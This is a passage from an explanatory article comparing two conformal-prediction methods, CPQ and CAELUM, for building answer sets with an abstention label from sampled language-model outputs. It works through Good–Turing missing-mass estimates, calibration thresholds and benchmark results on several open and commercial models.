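In the example, only "Sinclair Lewis" appears twice, so the estimate is 2/100. An eleventh draw would lower the missing mass from about 0.30 to about 0.28.

Answers seen twice matter because p × p is also the chance that the next two draws both produce a given unseen answer. If an answer appears exactly twice in 12 draws, its two appearances are equally likely to occupy any of the 66 pairs of positions, so the chance that they are the last two draws is 1/66. The expected fall after ten draws is therefore the expected number of answers seen exactly twice in 12 draws, divided by 66. The published formula uses the count from the ten draws already made and divides by 50. The difference disappears as the number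 of draws grows, but here the formula gives 0.020 instead of 0.015.

CPQ keeps sampling a question as long as the estimated fall is above a cut-off that is the same for every question. The researcher sets the cut-off on a separate part of the calibration data so that the average number of draws stays within a budget. If five draws all agree, no answer has appeared exactly twice, so the estimated fall is zero and sampling stops. If five draws give two answers twice each and a third once, the estimated fall is 4/25, or 0.16, so another draw is probably worthwhile.

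A single cut-off makes sense because draws can be moved between questions. If the last draw on one question lowered the missing mass by less than another draw would on a second question, moving that draw to the second question would lower the average missing mass. Noorani and colleagues prove that the best allocation uses a single cut-off when the model is a "perfect oracle", meaning that it gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct. The missing mass equals the probability that the correct answer is still unseen only under this condition.

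The rule also needs a minimum number of draws. After one draw nothing can have appeared twice, so the estimated fall is always zero and the rule, applied literally, would stop sampling. The paper acknowledges that both estimates are hard to make from very few draws.

### A label for everything else

CPQ allows the prediction set to contain one extra element, an abstention label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers that the model did not produce. If sampling failed on a question, a set with this label counts as covered.

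The nonconformity scores are:

score of a sampled answer = 1 − its estimated probability

score of the abstention label = 2 − estimated missing mass

In the experiments, the probability that remains after subtracting the missing mass is divided among the sampled answers in proportion to their frequencies. For the ten draws above, the remaining probability is 0.7.

| Element | Draws | Estimated probability | Score |
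|---|---|---|---|
| Upton Sinclair | 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Sinclair Lewis | 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Hemingway, Steinbeck and Buck | 1 each | 0.07 each | 0.93 each |
| Abstention label | | 0.30 | 1.70 |

A threshold of 0.9 would keep the first two answers. A threshold of 1.5 would keep all five answers, and one of 1.8 would also add the label. Sampled answers score at most 1 and the label scores at least 1, so a set includes the label only if it already includes every sampled answer. Noorani and colleagues designed the scores this way because they consider a set with the label less informative than a longer set without it.

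During calibration, CPQ records the score of the correct answer if the model produced it and the score of the label if not. It then sets the threshold with the usual rank rule. The coverage guarantee is marginal and requires only that the questions be exchangeable. It holds for every α, including those below the minimum achievable risk, because adding the label to the sampled answers ensures that the candidates always include a correct option, as on a multiple-choice exam.

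The coverage guarantee holds even if the estimates of the missing mass are poor, but the system then uses the label too often. In the 1,000-question example with α = 0.2, the threshold is the 801st score, which belongs to a question where sampling succeeded, so no set gets the label. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st score, so the label has to cover 51 of the 100 sampling failures. CPQ would put the label on only those 51 sets if the missing mass separated failures from successes perfectly, but on about half of all 1,000 sets if it were unrelated to failure.

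### Three tasks and two models

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on 250 questions about the shape that a list of coordinates draws, 250 about dates, and 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Llama 3 8B answered the questions about shapes and dates, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, answered the arithmetic problems. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They used half of each dataset for calibration and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

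The paper compares CPQ with CLM and with SCOPE-Gen, the method of Kladny and colleagues. Neither has an abstention label, so the researchers added one to each. They also tuned CPQ to use a similar number of draws. The table shows how often each method put the label in a set.

| Task | Coverage target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
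| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ's coverage was within about one percentage point of each target. SCOPE-Gen exceeded its target by eight points on both shapes and dates, so it probably used some of its labels to reach coverage beyond the target. The comparison also disadvantages both older methods, because neither was optimised to use few such labels.

CPQ's advantage shrank at stricter targets. For shapes at 90 per cent coverage, CPQ put the label on 76 per cent of sets and CLM on 77 per cent. For dates, CPQ put it on 72 per cent and CLM on 63 per cent, although CLM's coverage was only 84 per cent.

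These figures allow a rough check of whether the missing mass identifies the questions on which sampling failed. For shapes at the 60 per cent target, 39 per cent of sets were not covered and 7 per cent had the label, so sampling failed on at most 46 per cent of questions. If it failed no more often at the 90 per cent target, where the budget was presumably at least as large, the label covered failures on at most 36 per cent of questions, because another 10 per cent stayed uncovered. As 76 per cent of sets had the label, at most 47 per cent of the labels marked a real failure. Labelling sets at random would have been right about 46 per cent of the time. The calculation for dates gives a similar result. The estimates are noisy because each split had only 125 test questions, but they suggest that CPQ reduced its use of the label mainly by finding and keeping more correct answers, and less by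 recognising failures.

Another test used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written to be difficult for such models. It compared three versions of the method at 60 per cent coverage. With a fixed number of draws and a simple calibration rule, 16 per cent of sets had the label. Adaptive drawing reduced this to 11 per cent, and adding CPQ's scores reduced it to 4 per cent. But the average set grew from 0.85 answers to 3.47, so the user had more wrong answers to read. At 80 per cent coverage, the three versions had the label on 48, 41 and 40 per cent of sets.

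### When the model repeats one wrong answer

If a model answers "Upton Sinclair" ten times out of ten, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate may be accurate, since the model may have almost no chance of giving any other answer. But the correct answer is missing, and nothing in the samples indicates this.

This breaks the link between missing mass and sampling failure that holds under the perfect-oracle assumption. Azizi gives a real example from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Of the model's 50 answers to the question of which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, 36 were Antwerp and 14 were Madrid. The reference answer is Amsterdam. No answer appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is again zero.

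Such questions can also make the stopping rule end sampling too early. Suppose the model answers "Upton Sinclair" 95 per cent of the time and "Sinclair Lewis", the correct answer, 5 per cent of the time. Ten draws would all agree about 60 per cent of the time, and CPQ would then stop by the tenth draw. Ten more draws would have had a 40 per cent chance of including the correct answer.

They can also spoil the calibration. A sampling failure with an estimated missing mass of zero gets the highest possible score, 2. If 50 of the 100 failures in the example had this score, the threshold for α = 0.05 would be 2 and every set would get the label. The guarantee would hold, but the label would no longer distinguish one question from another.

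### Sampling over reworded questions

CAELUM first has the model write five versions of the question. These reword a factual question, or try to settle what the user means by an ambiguous one. Azizi's example is the question of what South Africa's capital is, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. The model answers each version ten times, and CAELUM groups the 50 answers by meaning.

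CAELUM then separates two kinds of disagreement. If the answers to each version are consistent but differ between versions, the question was probably ambiguous. If the ten answers to a single version disagree, the model probably lacks the knowledge. CAELUM measures both with entropy and uses them in the weights that adjust its scores.

The weights made little difference in the experiments on six datasets and five models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 25 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, sampling failed too often for the sets to reach a coverage target of 90 per cent. The threshold therefore rose so high that about 98 per cent of sets contained every group of sampled answers when the second kind of disagreement had no weight. Changing that weight altered the size of fewer than 4 per cent of sets.

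The matchability ceiling, which limits coverage to the share of questions whose reference answer matches a sample, thus almost entirely determined CAELUM's coverage. For Qwen3-8B, coverage was the same as the match rate on the test questions, which was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.37 on SimpleQA and 0.53 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

The real ceilings may be lower, because the matching rule is lenient. One of its tests accepts an answer if more than a quarter of the distinct words in the answer and the reference combined appear in both. "Upton Sinclair" and "Sinclair Lewis" share one distinct word out of three, so the rule would treat the wrong author as a match. Azizi checked for matches that the rule had missed by giving 4,118 rejected cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, which judged 168 of them to be matches. A larger Gemini model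 agreed with only 73 of those. Nobody checked the answers that the rule had accepted.

Going from 5 to 50 answers per question increased match rates on PopQA by only 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Using a larger model also helped, but unevenly. The table compares two sizes of Qwen3 in a new run with 50 answers per question.

| Dataset | Match rate, Qwen3-8B | Match rate, Qwen3-32B |
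|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| OpenNQ (questions from Google searches) | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| AmbigInst (partly ambiguous instructions) | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| SimpleQA | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| PopQA | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| All 2,104 questions | 61.1% | 66.0% |

Having four times as many parameters made almost no difference on SimpleQA. But both models ran with their reasoning mode off, and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning can greatly increase the share of factual questions with a correct sample. Both are also far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, so the table is weak evidence of how often those models fail.

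### Predicting failure from the question alone

CAELUM includes an optional classifier that predicts from the question alone whether any sampled answer will match the reference. The classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its features are a numerical representation of the question's meaning and surface details such as the question's length, first word and number of capitalised words.

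The researcher trains the classifier on one part of the data, then sets the filter's threshold using only those calibration questions that it predicts to be matchable. Let ρ be the share of the predicted-matchable questions on which sampling nevertheless fails. Azizi proves that coverage within this group satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

Suppose the classifier selects 700 of the 1,000 questions in the example, and sampling failed on 35 of them. Then ρ is 5 per cent, and with α = 0.2, coverage on the selected questions lies between 75 and 95 per cent. The upper limit is the matchability ceiling for those questions. The lower limit subtracts ρ because CAELUM's weights can rank some sampling failures ahead of successes.

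If ρ exceeds α, no threshold can reach the target, even within the selected group. In a separate audit of the classifier, which tested three cut-offs for its predicted probability, ρ usually exceeded α.

| Cut-off | Questions selected | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% |

At the strictest cut-off, the system would set aside four out of five questions, but the remaining failures would still make 90 per cent coverage impossible.

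A common measure of such classifiers is AUROC, the probability that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The question-only classifier scored 0.62 in the audit and 0.65 in another test with more training data.

In the main experiment, average coverage was 0.74 in the predicted-matchable group and 0.65 over all questions. The classifier achieved the higher figure only by selecting questions on which the model was more often right. The 0.74 average also leaves out evaluations in which the classifier ranked calibration questions poorly, and the theorem does not cover this exclusion. Adding those evaluations raises the average to 0.83, but only because the experiment replaced the poor predictions with the true outcomes, which a deployed system would not have.

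A better feature might improve the classifier. PopQA records how popular the subject of each question is, and adding this number to a version of the classifier that used only surface details raised its AUROC on that dataset from 0.69 to 0.80. Azizi presents the result as exploratory and notes that popularity may not be available for a new question. The result fits the suspicion that models fail mostly on obscure subjects.

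### A direct comparison at 50 samples

After sampling, a separate detector in CAELUM decides whether to add an abstention label. It is another logistic regression, with 15 features, including both kinds of disagreement, the sizes of the two largest groups of answers, the share of refusals and the question-only prediction. The detector does not need the missing mass, so it can learn, for example, that two large competing groups often mean failure even if no answer appears only once.

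Azizi compared it with the methods from CPQ on 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out the one where sampling never failed. All the methods had 50 answers per question and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The label counted as a correct member when sampling had failed.

| Method | AUROC | Sets with the label | Labels that marked a failure | Coverage, counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
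| CAELUM's detector | 0.78 | 46% | 57% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement within each version of the question | 0.70 | 51% | 48% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.55 | 88% | 37% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration module | | 85% | 38% | 98.7% |

The Good–Turing estimate was only slightly better than guessing. A system using it would have had to flag every question to catch 90 per cent of the failures. CPQ's calibration module put the label on every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. This is probably because, as described above, too many failures have an estimated missing mass of zero.

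The test omits CPQ's adaptive drawing, which is half of the method. It also violates the Good–Turing estimate's assumption of independent draws from one distribution, because the 50 answers came in batches of ten from five versions of the question. The sampling temperature was low, at 0.5, so fewer answers would appear exactly once. CPQ's main experiments used smaller average budgets, of 7 to 30 draws. The competing method's developer made the comparison, and no independent group seems to have repeated it. But the rough calculation from CPQ's own results also suggested that missing mass is of little help in identifying failures.

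The AUROC of 0.78 for CAELUM's detector may be too high for new questions. The detector trains on the other combinations of model and dataset, which include the same questions answered by other models. Different models tend to fail on the same questions (about four in five outcomes agree), so the training data contains information about the test questions. When Azizi removed all models of the same family from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.75, but the questions still overlapped. A logistic regression trained separately for each combination scored 0.72, but it had much less training data, so a fair estimate for new questions of a familiar type may lie between the two.

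### Why the label needs its own figures

A system that added the abstention label to every set and kept every sampled answer would have 100 per cent coverage by the definition in the last column of the table, but it would give no more correct answers than before. Coverage that counts the label therefore means little unless it is reported with both ordinary coverage (the share of sets that contain a correct answer) and the share of sets that contain the label.

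In the comparison above, CAELUM's detector achieved 92 per cent coverage with the label, while ordinary coverage was 65 per cent. The gap was larger in a small pilot with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model. On 30 test questions from SimpleQA, coverage was 97 per cent with the label and 63 per cent without it, and 29 of the 30 sets had the label.

CPQ's published comparison with the older methods gives coverage with the label and the share of sets that contain the label, but not ordinary coverage. For arithmetic at the 95 per cent target, 16 per cent of CPQ's sets contained the label, so the share of sets with a correct answer could be anywhere from 79 to 95 per cent.

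The label can still be useful if it is selective. With CAELUM's detector, about 54 per cent of sets had no label, and fewer than 8 per cent of all questions had neither a correct answer nor a label. At most about 14 per cent of the unlabelled sets therefore lacked a correct answer, compared with 35 per cent of all sets, so a user could reasonably trust the unlabelled sets more. But 43 per cent of the labels were false alarms, so a system that refused to answer labelled questions would withhold many correct answers.

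Another option is to send doubtful questions to a stronger model, but the gain depends on which questions are sent. In a pilot with Phi-4, a Microsoft model, as the second model, sending the 20 per cent of questions selected using a learned score raised ordinary coverage by 2.3 percentage points. A perfect choice of the same number of questions would have raised it by 13.1 points.
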